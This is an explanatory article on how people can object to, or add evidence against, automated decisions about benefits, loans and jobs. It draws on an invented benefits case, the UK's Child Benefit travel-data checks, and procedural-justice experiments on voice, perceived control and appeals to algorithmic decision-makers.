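# Objections and additional evidence: how people can influence automated decisions about them

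## What are objection and additional-evidence channels?

An automated decision is one that software makes with no human involvement, or only nominal involvement, in the individual case. Agencies, banks and employers use automated decisions to determine who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview. The person the decision is about, called the decision subject, may be able to respond. An objection channel lets them say that a proposed or issued decision is wrong and ask for a different one. An additional-evidence channel lets them supply facts or documents that the system lacked or had wrong. Either channel can be a web page, a phone line, a letter or a hearing. A decision system is contestable if people can challenge its decisions and get mistakes corrected.

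In an invented example, Susan Jones earns £900 a month from a part-time job and receives a benefit that ends once monthly income passes £1,500. The agency that pays it uses a computer program to match claimants to tax records. Another Susan Jones, in another town, earns £2,400 a month, and the program adds her wages to the first woman's claim. The agency now has a monthly income of £3,300 on file, and its software is about to stop the payments. The software has added correctly and applied the right rule, but £2,400 of that income belongs to someone else. Such mix-ups do occur. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) lists records of a different person with the same name among the errors that get into automated decisions.

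### From data match to tribunal

A case like this can pass through six stages, and what Jones can do changes from one to the next.

| Stage | What happens | What Jones can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The agency obtains tax records, and the program files the other woman's wages under Jones's claim | Correct the record, if the agency shows it to her |
| Score or rule | Software adds up the income and compares it with the limit | Nothing while it runs |
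| Provisional decision | The agency writes that payments will stop in a month | Object, and send payslips or a letter from her employer |
| Final decision | The agency stops the payments or drops the matter | Ask for an internal review |
| Internal review | The same agency reconsiders the case | Object again and add whatever she has found since |
| Tribunal | An independent body hears the dispute | Argue her case and give evidence within the tribunal's rules |

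Many accounts of contesting start only around the fourth row. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics principles. The submissions describe a process that begins with a decision. The person then learns of it, receives some explanation, finds a way to request a review and gets a new decision, and may repeat these steps until no further review is available. Most submissions relied on the kinds of bodies that already review human decisions, either the original decision-maker or an outside body such as an ombudsman or court. Academics and companies wrote most of the submissions, so the analysis is better evidence of what institutions expect to offer than of what claimants want.

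Jones would benefit from an earlier channel. In a 2021 article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research news site, members of the same team suggested letting people check and correct the information a system has taken into account, which might give them some control over the outcome and reduce later disputes. This is a proposal, not a measured result, but the logic is hard to fault in a case of mistaken identity, where the only error was in the first row of the table.

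American law puts part of this duty on the agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Income and eligibility verification system* section, states must tell applicants for several benefit programmes that they will consult such records. Before an agency cuts or stops benefits because of certain tax information, it must take steps to independently verify the amount, the period, and whether the person actually had the money for their own use. It must then tell the person what it found and give them a chance to contest the findings. Checking whose money it is, if done properly, would reveal that it belonged to the second Susan Jones before the first lost any benefits.

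### Before or after the payments stop

If Jones hears of the problem while her payments continue, correcting the mistake takes her an afternoon of finding payslips. If the agency stops the payments before asking, she has to find the same payslips while short of rent. Even if she wins and gets all the money back, she will have gone some weeks without it.

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, used airline passenger data to look for people who were still drawing Child Benefit after moving abroad. It suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, then gave the claimant a month to prove residence. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC did this to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed that 38% were ineligible. Another 59% had either proved they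 were eligible or been removed from the exercise because payroll records showed they were still working in Britain. The data included trips that people had booked and then cancelled, and it made some residents of Northern Ireland look absent because they had come home over the land border from Ireland.

The 59% may be somewhat too high. After the complaints began, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and the auditors thought this probably made the checks less strict. In the 2024 pilot, which had stricter checks, the comparable share was 46%. If the 2025 share were also 46%, about 11,000 claimants would still have temporarily lost payments they were entitled to.

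Since March 2026, HMRC has written to claimants before suspending their payments and given them at least a month to answer. If it then suspends the payments, claimants get another month before it decides. They can then ask for an internal review, which HMRC calls mandatory reconsideration, and appeal. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, had taken the decisions to suspend and terminate, so these were not automated decisions in the strict sense. That makes little difference to the question of timing, because the family is without its payment either way.

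The new order also shifts the cost of delay from claimants to the agency, which writes first and keeps paying those who answer. Suspending first leaves claimants without money while their replies sit unread. The money at risk from writing first seems modest compared with the harm of cutting off thousands of eligible families. A month of Child Benefit for one child is about £117 at 2026–27 rates, and HMRC can treat an overpayment as a debt, although collecting it from someone who has emigrated may be difficult. There is some case for suspending at once, which HMRC thought the pilot supported because 61% of enquiries ended in a finding of ineligibility. But the sums would have to be much larger, or the data much better, to justify it.

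Loan and job applicants have no existing payment to keep going, but they can still lose out if a correction comes too late. Once an employer has hired somebody else, correcting the application does the rejected candidate little good. A provisional rejection, which the employer has announced but not yet acted on, at least keeps the post open while the candidate replies.

### Disputing the result and changing its basis

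An objection disputes the result, while new evidence changes the information it is based on. Jones could object without adding any facts, for instance by pointing out that the agency had applied the limit for a single person to a household with children. She could also add evidence without objecting, by answering a routine request for payslips. If she writes "these wages are not mine" and encloses a letter from her employer, she does both in one submission.

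How much evidence the claimant must send depends on whether she wants a review or a reversal. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate a triggering standard, enough to start a review, from an overturn standard, enough to reverse the decision. An unsupported denial that points to a second Susan Jones might reasonably be enough to start a review, but a reversal will probably require a document. If an agency demands enough proof for a reversal before it will start a review, it in effect merges the two standards and leaves the claimant to do the investigating.

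Evidence comes in two sorts, and Freiesleben and colleagues give a formal account of each. The agency's rule, *d*, returns "stop" for any income above £1,500. The income on file, *x̃*, is £3,300, and Jones's true income, *x*, is £900, so *d*(*x̃*) is "stop" and *d*(*x*) is "pay". If the rule is sound, Jones can prove *x*, and the two results differ, then the decision is wrong by the agency's own standard. The agency could dispute this only by questioning its own rule. Jones does not have to argue that the income limit is unfair or that the software is badly made.

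Now suppose instead that the wages really are Jones's, but they are back pay from a job that ended in the spring, and the system has no field for back pay. Every value on file is correct, but Jones has a fact of a kind the system doesn't use. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. If *X* is the set of features the system uses and *E* is the further facts, the evidence is overruling when *X* and *E* together warrant a different decision than *X* alone. They prove that adding *E* cannot raise the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the predictions are the best possible both with and without it.

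That assumption is a large one because, as Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge, decision-makers do not usually have a model that can weigh whatever a claimant sends in. The software can process a corrected income directly, but a person has to judge what back pay means, and Jones has to explain why it should matter. The same upload page may accept both, but the second kind of evidence takes far more work to review.

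### What the channels are not

"Your income exceeds the limit" explains the agency's decision to Jones, but it doesn't tell her about the other woman's wages. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) distinguishes explanation, which addresses why a decision was made, from contestation, which addresses whether it was correct. Stewart lists five ways in which contestation can fail, and a better explanation fixes only the first, in which the person doesn't know the reason for the decision. Jones might know the reason but have no means of checking it, or have proof but nowhere to send it. The appeal office might have no stated criteria. Or she might win her appeal but see no correction follow, in which case next month's data match could attach the same wages to her claim again. The list is conceptual and does not show how common each failure is.

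Huang and Grote make a related point using the example of a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result, might expose the error if it mentioned that ratio and gave a threshold she already meets, but it might equally mention something else. They propose showing the applicant her record and asking whether it is right. This is clearly better for errors of this type, and it is already a simple evidence channel.

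Human oversight lets a person check or change what the software produces, but that person need not hear from the decision subject. HMRC says its staff took each decision to suspend Child Benefit, yet thousands of eligible people lost payments. An official looking at a passenger record cannot see that the family cancelled the holiday unless someone tells them or they consult another source, as HMRC did when it went back to the payroll records.

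An opt-out lets a person decline automated treatment altogether. The closest legal example is Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which Lyons and colleagues describe as a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. The right to contest such a decision is separate, in Article 22(3). The difference matters to Jones because opting out would change who decides but leave the file unchanged, and a clerk who added £2,400 to £900 would reach the same answer as the computer.

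In computer science, recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a different result next time. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have earned an interview, and then do another internship. Freiesleben and colleagues write that recourse accepts the decision as valid, whereas contesting a decision assumes it may be mistaken. Huang and Grote add that recourse aims at a future decision and contesting at a past one. Recourse would not help Jones, who would be advised to bring her income below £1,500 when it is already £900.

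### Three kinds of control

Both channels give people voice in decisions about them, meaning the opportunity to state views or facts to whoever decides. Voice may or may not amount to control, depending on the kind of control meant.

Process control is influence over the information and arguments that the decision-maker considers. Jones has it if the reviewer takes her employer's letter into account. Decision control is power over the outcome, such as a veto. Perceived control is how much influence people say they have over the process or the outcome. Researchers usually measure it by asking them. For example, *Control! Why employees should have a voice in automated decision-making* (Hellwig, Schmid-Palzer and Maier, 2025) used questionnaires that participants answered after reading about a decision at work.

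Jones can have any of these without the other two. Suppose she uploads the letter and a reviewer reads it carefully, but the agency never acknowledges it, so she assumes it was lost. She had process control, but no power to decide the outcome and no sense of having influenced it. Now suppose the agency's form has a box that cancels the proposed stop when ticked, and nobody will look at anything she sends. She ticks the box because she thinks it confirms receipt of the letter. In this case she has only decision control. The design would be odd, but it shows that a person can have a veto without being heard or knowing that she has it.

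The remaining combination, in which a person feels she had influence but had none, doesn't need such a contrived example. The agency thanks Jones warmly for her evidence, gives her a reference number and assures her that her views matter. She reports on a questionnaire that she had a good deal of influence. But nobody opens the attachment with her evidence, and her payments stop on the date given in the first letter.

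## Why might being heard give a person control?

An agency thanked Susan Jones for her evidence but never opened it, so she felt she had influenced the decision when she hadn't. Psychologists have two main explanations of why people want to be heard. It may help them get the right result, or it may show that somebody respects them. By the first explanation, Jones got nothing she wanted, but by the second she may have got a good part of it, at least until she found out that her evidence was never opened.

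### Control as a route to a fair result

The older explanation comes from John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor. Their 1975 book founded the study of procedural justice, which concerns how fair people find a procedure, apart from its outcome. Thibaut and Walker sorted procedures by who holds process control and who holds decision control. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains that their idea of process control covers investigating as well as speaking. Jones would have more process control if the agency showed her which tax record its program had matched to her claim.

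*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of three decades of this research, compares four ways of settling a dispute. People who bargain keep control over both the process and the decision. In mediation, they give up some control over the process but can still refuse the deal. In an adversarial court, the kind used in England and the United States, the parties choose and present the evidence, and the judge decides. In a purely inquisitorial system, an official both collects the evidence and decides. An agency that matches records, applies a rule and then writes to the claimant is close to a purely inquisitorial system.

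Thibaut and Walker argue, roughly, that when people can't settle a conflict themselves, they hand the decision to a third party and accept the risk that it will go badly for them. Process control reduces that risk because people know details of their own case that the third party doesn't. Jones knows who employs her and what she earns. If the agency uses this information, it is more likely to decide correctly. On this account, process control is a means to a better decision, so Jones would have no reason to want it if nothing she sent could affect the result.

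In their early experiments, Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and ways of resolving them, described without words like "judge" and "lawyer". A strong majority thought the adversarial arrangement was the fairest. MacCoun reports that later studies found the same in European countries with inquisitorial courts, although Sevier cites a study in which Dutch participants preferred the inquisitorial system.

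*How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures* surveyed 413 people in California, Oregon and Utah shortly after their civil cases were filed, so unlike students judging imaginary disputes, they had something to lose. Like the students, they judged procedures by who had control, but they preferred a third party to have it, and they particularly liked having a lawyer speak for them. They least liked procedures in which they would speak freely with the other side. Evidently, people can want their case put without wanting to put it themselves, and an agency that offers only a blank text box overlooks this.

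Process control can also reduce accuracy. Sevier describes an experiment by Lind, Thibaut and Walker in which participants gathered facts for a court, some as partisan advocates and others as neutral investigators. The advocates passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while the investigators passed on favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly equal proportions. However, when Thibaut and colleagues told decision-makers how similar earlier cases had ended, the information swayed those using an inquisitorial procedure but not those who heard from two sides. An agency should therefore expect claimants to be selective, but it still has good reason to hear from them.

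### Being heard as a sign of respect

The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler accepted that voice makes procedures seem fairer but doubted that control was the main reason. In their 1988 group-value model, which they later extended into a relational model of authority, people depend on groups whose authorities could neglect, exploit or exclude them. People can't observe an authority's motives directly, so they look for signs in how it treats people. Lind and Tyler thought they look above all at whether the procedure is neutral, whether the authority is trustworthy, and what their treatment implies about their own standing. Somebody who listens to Jones treats her as a person whose word counts, which matters to her even if the payments stop.

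In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to save court time by sending car-accident claims of up to $15,000 to a short, informal arbitration hearing whose result was not binding. MacCoun, who worked on the evaluation, reports that cases then took longer to finish. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45%, because people who would once have settled now went to a hearing. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants gave telling their side of the story as their main motive, ahead of winning or saving money. They may have said this to be polite, but they had also passed up settlements, which suggests that being heard mattered to them. However, the hearing also offered a verdict on the merits, and the wish for one could explain its popularity too.

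The relational account also implies that voice matters less to people who don't care about their standing with the authority. A survey of union members of several ethnicities provides some evidence for this. A fair procedure generally made people more willing to accept a supervisor's decision, except among a small group who identified strongly with their own minority and weakly with American society.

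### Speaking after the decision

The two accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for people who speak after the decision is final. If voice matters only because it can improve the result, speaking then should seem no fairer than staying silent. If it matters because being heard shows respect, speaking should still seem fairer. If it matters for both reasons, people who speak before the decision should give the highest fairness ratings, those who speak afterwards somewhat lower ones, and those who stay silent the lowest.

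Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in a 1990 experiment. They gave students a simulated work task in which the experimenter set the workload, and randomly assigned each student to one of three conditions.

| Condition | What the student could say | What the experimenter did |
|---|---|---|
| Voice before the decision | Gave an opinion on a demanding workload that the experimenter described as tentative | Announced a final workload closer to what students had asked for |
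| Voice after the decision | Gave an opinion after hearing that the workload was final and would not change | Listened, then calmly restated the original decision |
| No voice | Nothing | Set the workload |

Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it less fair, but still fairer than students who had no say did. Ratings should fall in this order if both influence and respect matter. The size of the gap between speaking before and speaking afterwards is harder to interpret, because the students who spoke before the decision also ended up with a lighter workload, which may explain some of their approval.

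Students in both voice conditions felt more in control than those with no voice, including the students who had just heard that nothing they said would matter. Lind and colleagues suggested that people may misattribute control to themselves and so call a procedure fair when it plainly isn't. This weakens the experiment as a test, because the students who spoke late may have been reacting to influence they wrongly thought they had. The experiment still shows that a procedure can seem fair without real influence. An earlier correlational analysis by Earley and Lind had suggested that perceived control did not explain the effect of voice, but given the 1990 result, it could explain part of the effect.

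Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, note that participants in such late-voice conditions often think their comments might somehow count. Their experiments measured people's hopes before the result was known. They gave 129 students five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box and told them the half judged most creative would win $5. Some students then wrote about why their ideas deserved to win. The others heard that researchers normally ask for this but would skip it today, and wrote about their home towns. Nobody graded the lists, and the experimenters chose the winners at random.

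Arguing their case raised students' expectations of how well they would do by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. It also made them rate the procedure as fairer, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale. But expectations and fairness ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.035), so the higher expectations don't seem to have produced the higher ratings.

A second experiment, with 355 participants, added a group who wrote about their home towns without being told that anyone could explain their ideas. The average fairness rating was 6.58 among participants who had the chance to explain their ideas, 6.28 among those who weren't told about it, and 6.09 among those whom the experimenter openly denied it. Feeling valued by the experimenter statistically accounted for much of the gap between those given the chance and those denied it, but not for the smaller gap between those given the chance and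 those who weren't told about it.

This only moderately favours Lind and Tyler. Participants rated their own value to the experimenter and the fairness of the procedure on the same questionnaire, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.67, so both could reflect a general good impression. The contest also differs from a benefits claim because half the students had to lose, so giving everybody a say could not improve everybody's chances. Jones can prove her income without reducing anyone else's chances, and if she thinks a letter from her employer will help, she may well be right.

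Other studies give mixed evidence on whether people value being heard because it gives them control. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment*, which surveyed 157 production workers about budgeting, found support for the idea that voice seems fair because it gives control, but did not confirm that people value expressing themselves for its own sake. In *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), people were promised different amounts of influence over the evaluation of their own written work, and those who were more appreciative of having a say also thought the process was more just. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) asked job seekers to choose between hypothetical hiring systems and found that the value they placed on an appeal did not rise with the system's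 error rate.

Some of this disagreement may arise because researchers question people at different stages. MacCoun describes a 1999 study by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people choosing a procedure in advance wanted the one most likely to get them the best outcome. Once they had an outcome, they judged the procedure by how well they had been treated. An agency that surveys claimants after closing their cases will therefore learn mostly about how well it treated them and little about whether its evidence channel works.

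### When having a say makes things worse

People find it hard to feel respected once they see that nobody listened. Psychologists call it a frustration effect when people who had a say react worse to a bad result than people who had none. Robert Folger did some of the early work on how such reactions arise, and his 1977 study of unequal pay brought the word "voice" into this research from the economist Albert Hirschman. According to MacCoun, a 1979 study by Folger and three colleagues found that other people's opinions of an allocation affect how fair it seems. If Jones learns that other claimants also sent payslips and lost their payments, she can no longer blame a badly written letter for her own refusal.

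The frustration effect seems to be an exception. Across 45 studies that MacCoun cites, fair procedures generally mattered more when the outcome was poor, the opposite of what we would expect if frustration were widespread. In Hildreth and colleagues' second experiment, voice raised people's hopes, but its effect on their reactions did not differ reliably between winners and losers. *How do people react to negative procedures?* (2005) found that an experimenter's openly biased attitudes provoked the worst reactions only among people who were denied a say.

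But the losers in a creativity contest had no reason to think their explanations had gone unread, whereas Jones might. If the final letter repeats the £3,300 figure and doesn't mention her employer, she can work out that her evidence was ignored. An agency that ignores people will therefore leave them more satisfied if it hides the fact.

### Being heard and getting a correction

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a list of rules for fair procedures. It includes two separate rules that people tend to confuse when they talk about "voice". Representativeness requires a procedure to take account of the concerns of the people it affects, and correctability requires a way to change or reverse a bad decision. Sedikides, Hart and De Cremer (2008) cite Leventhal for a right to appeal decisions that people find objectionable.

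A procedure can provide either a hearing or correction without the other. An official might listen to Jones for an hour but have no power to restart her payments. When HMRC checked payroll records and dropped Child Benefit enquiries into people still working in Britain, it corrected mistakes without those people having to say anything.

Correction matters most where the dispute is about a fact. Thibaut and Walker treated nearly all legal disputes as conflicts over who gets what, in which a fair division matters more than the truth. Sevier's experiments suggest that the public disagrees. People saw cases that depend on an uncertain fact, such as who committed a murder, as far more about truth than justice. Jones's dispute is about whose wages are on her file. She might appreciate a sympathetic hearing, but it is a poor substitute for removing the other woman's £2,400.

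### Is it manipulation to make people feel in control?

If voice makes people feel in control even when they aren't, an authority can give them that feeling instead of actual influence. Ronald Cohen raised this worry in 1985 about employers who give staff a limited part in decisions. Cohen argued that because employers and employees have conflicting interests, limited participation may be a way to win employees' loyalty. The sociologist Erving Goffman had described something similar in 1952. Confidence tricksters "cool out" a victim by helping them accept the loss and go home quietly, and Goffman thought the complaint departments of shops did much the same.

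The worry is practical because how fair a procedure seems changes what people do. In a study of court-ordered arbitration in nine American states, litigants' decisions to accept an award were more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). For Jones, accepting the result would mean not asking for an internal review. The channel can make a procedure seem fair even if few people use it. *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 undergraduates, found that the opportunity to speak predicted how fair people thought a procedure was, while actually speaking did not.

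MacCoun gives two examples of authorities who understood this. An insurance executive asked how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, in the hope that fewer clients would contest their claims. In another case, lawyers had negotiated a settlement, but the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and listened to her story. She then agreed to the settlement.

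The usual reply is that being heard is valuable in itself, so the plaintiff got something real. This reply has considerable merit. In *Procedural Justice*, Solum (2004) sets out a principle of participation alongside one of accuracy, and treats meaningful participation as a condition of legitimate authority, not only a way to get better results. People often want to tell an official how a decision has affected them even when they know it will stand. Someone who listens and tells them honestly that nothing can change has not tricked them. MacCoun adds that psychologists often consider it healthy to adjust to what one cannot change.

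The reply depends on somebody listening. Lind and Tyler's explanation is that voice shows a person that the authority takes her seriously. If nobody opens Jones's attachment, the authority has not taken her seriously, and she is as mistaken in feeling respected as in feeling in control. Nobody has heard her, so the value of being heard can't justify an automatic thank-you message.

It also fails when the listener lets her believe the hearing can change more than it can. A reasonable test is whether she would be content with the hearing if she knew exactly what it could change. MacCoun does not report what the plaintiff in the empty courtroom believed. The hearing was a kindness if she knew the judge was only listening, but if she thought her testimony might alter the settlement, she was misled, partly by the judge's robe. Telling people the truth may not be enough, since the students in the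 1990 experiment felt more in control even though they had been told plainly that the decision was final. An agency would have to find out what claimants believe and compare it with how often their evidence changes anything.

Even an attentive and candid hearing does a person more harm than good if it leads her to lose a remedy. Suppose an official listens carefully to Jones and explains that only an internal review can restore her payments, but Jones feels so much better afterward that she misses the deadline. She was heard and told the truth, but she is still without her benefit because of another woman's wages.

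## Do these channels make people feel more in control when a machine decides?

The students in the 1990 workload experiment felt more in control after giving an opinion, even when the experimenter had just told them it would change nothing. But they were talking to a person who listened. When Susan Jones uploads a letter to a benefits website, she may not know whether anybody will read it. Researchers have recently run similar experiments in which software makes the decision. In most of them, people thought a procedure was fairer if it included a say or an appeal. It is less clear whether people also felt more in control, partly because many of the researchers asked about fairness instead.

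### How researchers measure perceived control

Researchers typically ask about perceived control by having people rate their agreement with a statement, such as "I could influence the decision", on a seven-point scale. An average over several statements is more reliable than a single answer because slips and misreadings partly cancel out.

A question's wording affects what it measures. "I could express my views" is about voice, "I could influence what the decision-maker considered" is about process control, and "I could influence the outcome" is closer to decision control. After sending in her employer's letter, Jones might agree that she could express her views but disagree that she could influence the outcome. Averaging those two answers would put her in the middle of the scale, which matches neither answer.

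A fairness scale can hide the same difference. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) measured procedural fairness with seven questions. One is about voice and another is about influence over the outcome. The other five cover consistency, bias, the factors behind the decision, ethics, and whether there is a way to correct the outcome. A new appeal form could raise the total by improving answers to the question about correction, even if nobody felt they had more influence.

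It also matters whose control the question is about. Jones can report how much influence she felt she had, but someone reading about an invented claimant has to guess how the claimant would feel. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) asked people whether they thought a fictional litigant felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments. Their answers are useful for learning what the public thinks of a procedure, but they are weaker evidence of how it feels to go through one.

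### Having a say at work

Hellwig, Schmid-Palzer and Maier (2025) asked about control directly in two studies, each with 108 people. Participants read about a decision at work and imagined that it concerned them. The four versions varied whether a human or a computer made the decision and whether the employee was given a chance to express their views. Participants then rated their satisfaction with the process, trust, job satisfaction and perceived control.

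People who had a say gave higher ratings for satisfaction, trust and job satisfaction, whether a human or a computer decided. Perceived control mediated the effect. People with a say felt more in control, and those who felt more in control gave higher ratings. So for people imagining a decision at work, having a say seems to increase their sense of control when a machine decides.

However, the samples are small. If the groups were equal in size, each study compared 54 people who had a say with 54 who didn't. That is enough to reliably detect a difference of a little over half a standard deviation, but it may well miss a smaller one. The studies could reliably detect that a say matters less when a computer decides only if its effect were about a full standard deviation smaller than when a human decides. They are therefore reasonable evidence that having a say helps with both kinds of decision-maker,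 but they can't show that it helps equally.

In an earlier experiment, Hellwig, Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Let the user have a say*, had 138 people monitor temperature scales on a screen. A computer system decided how many scales each person would watch in the final round. Participants who could tell the system how many they wanted thought it was fairer than those who could not did. Perceived fairness mediated the effect of having a say on trust and job satisfaction.

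This experiment is close to the 1990 one, with software in place of the experimenter. One advantage is that participants had to do the work themselves, although watching a few extra temperature scales matters much less than losing a benefit. Hellwig and colleagues reported effects on fairness, trust and job satisfaction, so the experiment is better evidence that people like having a say than that it makes them feel in control. Participants were also stating how many scales they would like to watch. They couldn't be mistaken about that preference, so the system had no error to correct.

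In the vignette studies, voice appears to work through perceived control, and in the monitoring task it appears to work through fairness. Both accounts could be right. A mediation analysis can test only the mediators the study measured, and support for one doesn't rule out others.

### Why a mediator doesn't prove the causal path

The usual analysis fits two equations. Let *X* be 1 for people who had a say and 0 for people who didn't, let *M* be perceived control, and let *Y* be satisfaction. Leaving out the constants:

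*M* = *aX* + error

*Y* = *c′X* + *bM* + error

*a* is how much having a say raises perceived control, and *b* is how much more satisfied people in the same condition are for each extra point of perceived control. The product *ab* is the part of the effect on satisfaction that supposedly comes through perceived control, and *c′* is the rest.

People were randomly assigned to get a say or not, so *a* is a causal effect. *b* may not be, because feeling in control wasn't randomly assigned, and people who felt more in control may differ from the others in ways that also affect their satisfaction.

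An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that having a say improves people's mood by one point, that each point of mood adds one point to their answers about both control and satisfaction, and that perceived control itself has no effect on satisfaction. Each answer also contains random error, which varies as much as mood naturally does from person to person. People with a say will then report one more point of control, so *a* is 1. Within each condition, people who report one more point of control will report half a point more satisfaction on average, because both answers partly reflect the same mood, so *b* is 0.5 and *ab* is 0.5. The total effect of voice on satisfaction is one point, so a researcher would conclude that half of it runs through perceived control, when in fact none of it does.

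Chen and colleagues, who used a similar method, explain what a better test would require. Experimenters would have to set each person's belief to exactly what it would have been in the other condition, which nobody can reliably do. The alternative is to assume that nothing else affects both the mediator and the outcome after adjusting for the experimental condition and people's existing attitudes. They call this assumption strong and say that data cannot verify it. They measured people's trust in legal authorities beforehand and adjusted for it, since a distrustful person is likely to give low ratings to everything, but this would not account for other common causes, such as mood.

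Satisfaction could also produce perceived control, rather than the reverse, because someone who is pleased with a process may infer that they had some influence over it.

A better test would give everyone a say but vary how much control they think they have. For example, an experimenter could tell half of them that comments like theirs change 40% of decisions and the other half that they change 1%. If the first group were more satisfied, the case for control would be stronger. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because people might also think better of an agency that often changes its decisions.

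Most of this doesn't matter to an agency that only wants to know whether a channel makes claimants feel more in control. Random assignment identifies that effect, *a*. The claim that people are satisfied because they feel in control is less well supported.

### A right to contest a refused loan

Yurrita and colleagues recruited 279 people online and analysed the answers of the 267 who passed at least one of two attention checks. Everyone read about Kim, who had applied for a loan on a bank's website and received a refusal by email a few hours later. The loan was for either a house or a holiday. Some participants saw how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result. Some read that a bank employee checked cases in which the software had low confidence, and others that the process was fully automated. The text then gave one of three accounts of what Kim could do next:

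- **No right to contest.** The bank offered no way to challenge a refusal, because of time constraints.
- **New information.** Kim could object and send anything that supported the application. The same system would then reassess it, along with the same employee if one had overseen the original decision.
- **New decision-maker.** Kim could ask for a human who had not been involved before. This person would make a completely new decision, but only with the information Kim had already provided.

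The combinations produced 24 versions with about 11 participants each, but the main comparison had nearly 90 people in each of its three groups.

A right to contest made the procedure seem clearly fairer, with a partial eta squared of 0.14. This statistic is the variation in ratings that a factor explains, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that nothing in the experiment explains. By the usual rule of thumb in psychology, 0.14 is a large effect. The effect did not detectably depend on whether Kim received an explanation, whether an employee checked uncertain cases, or whether the loan was for a house. The two kinds of appeal raised fairness ratings by about the same amount.

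Much of this effect comes from the question about correcting the outcome, for which the partial eta squared was 0.46. Yurrita and colleagues call this somewhat unsurprising. Participants had just read that Kim could or could not contest the refusal, so their answers reflect what they had read more than how they felt about it. The questions about voice and influence are more informative. On a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), the average answers were as follows.

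| What Kim could do | Kim had a voice | Kim had influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and send new information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask for a new human decision | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Perceived voice rose by more than a point, but perceived influence rose by only 0.4 or 0.5, and the average participant still disagreed that Kim had either. Each measure comes from a single question, and neither analysis was preregistered. The rise in perceived influence is also not much larger than chance might produce. The uncertainty reported with each average is about 0.16, which must be a standard error given its size. If so, the larger increase, 0.48, is about twice the standard error of the difference, and the smaller one is less than twice.

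The participants may have been right, so these figures don't necessarily show that the two channels failed. They didn't know how often the bank changed its decisions. In one version, Kim's objection went back to the system that had just refused the loan, and in the other, the new decision-maker would see the same file. The story also didn't suggest that Kim had anything useful to add, so it was sensible to doubt that Kim had much influence. If almost no objections succeed, −1.2 is a more accurate answer than 2, and a designer who raised it without changing the success rate would have made things worse.

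In written comments, 47 of the 267 participants wanted Kim to be able to discuss or negotiate the decision with a person. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that contesting might work better as a dialogue than as an appeal form. This is plausible, but no participant read about a dialogue, so we can't tell whether one would have raised perceived influence above zero.

The results seem to conflict with earlier work by Lyons and colleagues, whose participants gave "voice" as a reason for preferring an appeal that accepted new information. But those participants were comparing several kinds of appeal and explaining their preferences in their own words. People can think one channel gives them more of a voice than the alternatives and still rate the voice it gives them as low.

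### A hearing before an AI judge

If people think a human decision-maker is fairer than a machine, a chance to speak might make the machine seem just as fair. Chen and colleagues tested this with invented court cases. In their first study, 1,710 Americans read about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a damaged camera, bail before a drugs trial or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version, but the versions varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy or impossible to follow. The second study had 5,086 participants and used only the bail case.

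In the algorithm's version of a hearing, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider. Participants read that this allowed the algorithm to evaluate his credibility and emotions. A real defendant would have to trust that this was true, so the experiment probably shows the effect a hearing can have when people believe it works.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Averages for the second study, calculated from its regression results, look like this:

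| Who decides on bail | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

A hearing made the algorithm seem fairer, but it did the same for the human judge. The human seemed 0.52 points fairer than the algorithm when neither held a hearing, and 0.65 points fairer when both did. The gap narrowed, to 0.29 points, only when the algorithm held a hearing and the human didn't. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". Reasoning that people could follow added about another 0.3 points, so an algorithm with both advantages would seem roughly as fair as a human judge with neither.

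Whether this comparison is fair depends on the alternative. If an agency has far too few staff to hear every claimant in person, while its software could take input from all of them, people might reasonably be as content with the software. But if the agency could offer the same hearing through a person or software, these results give no reason to think that people would stop preferring a human.

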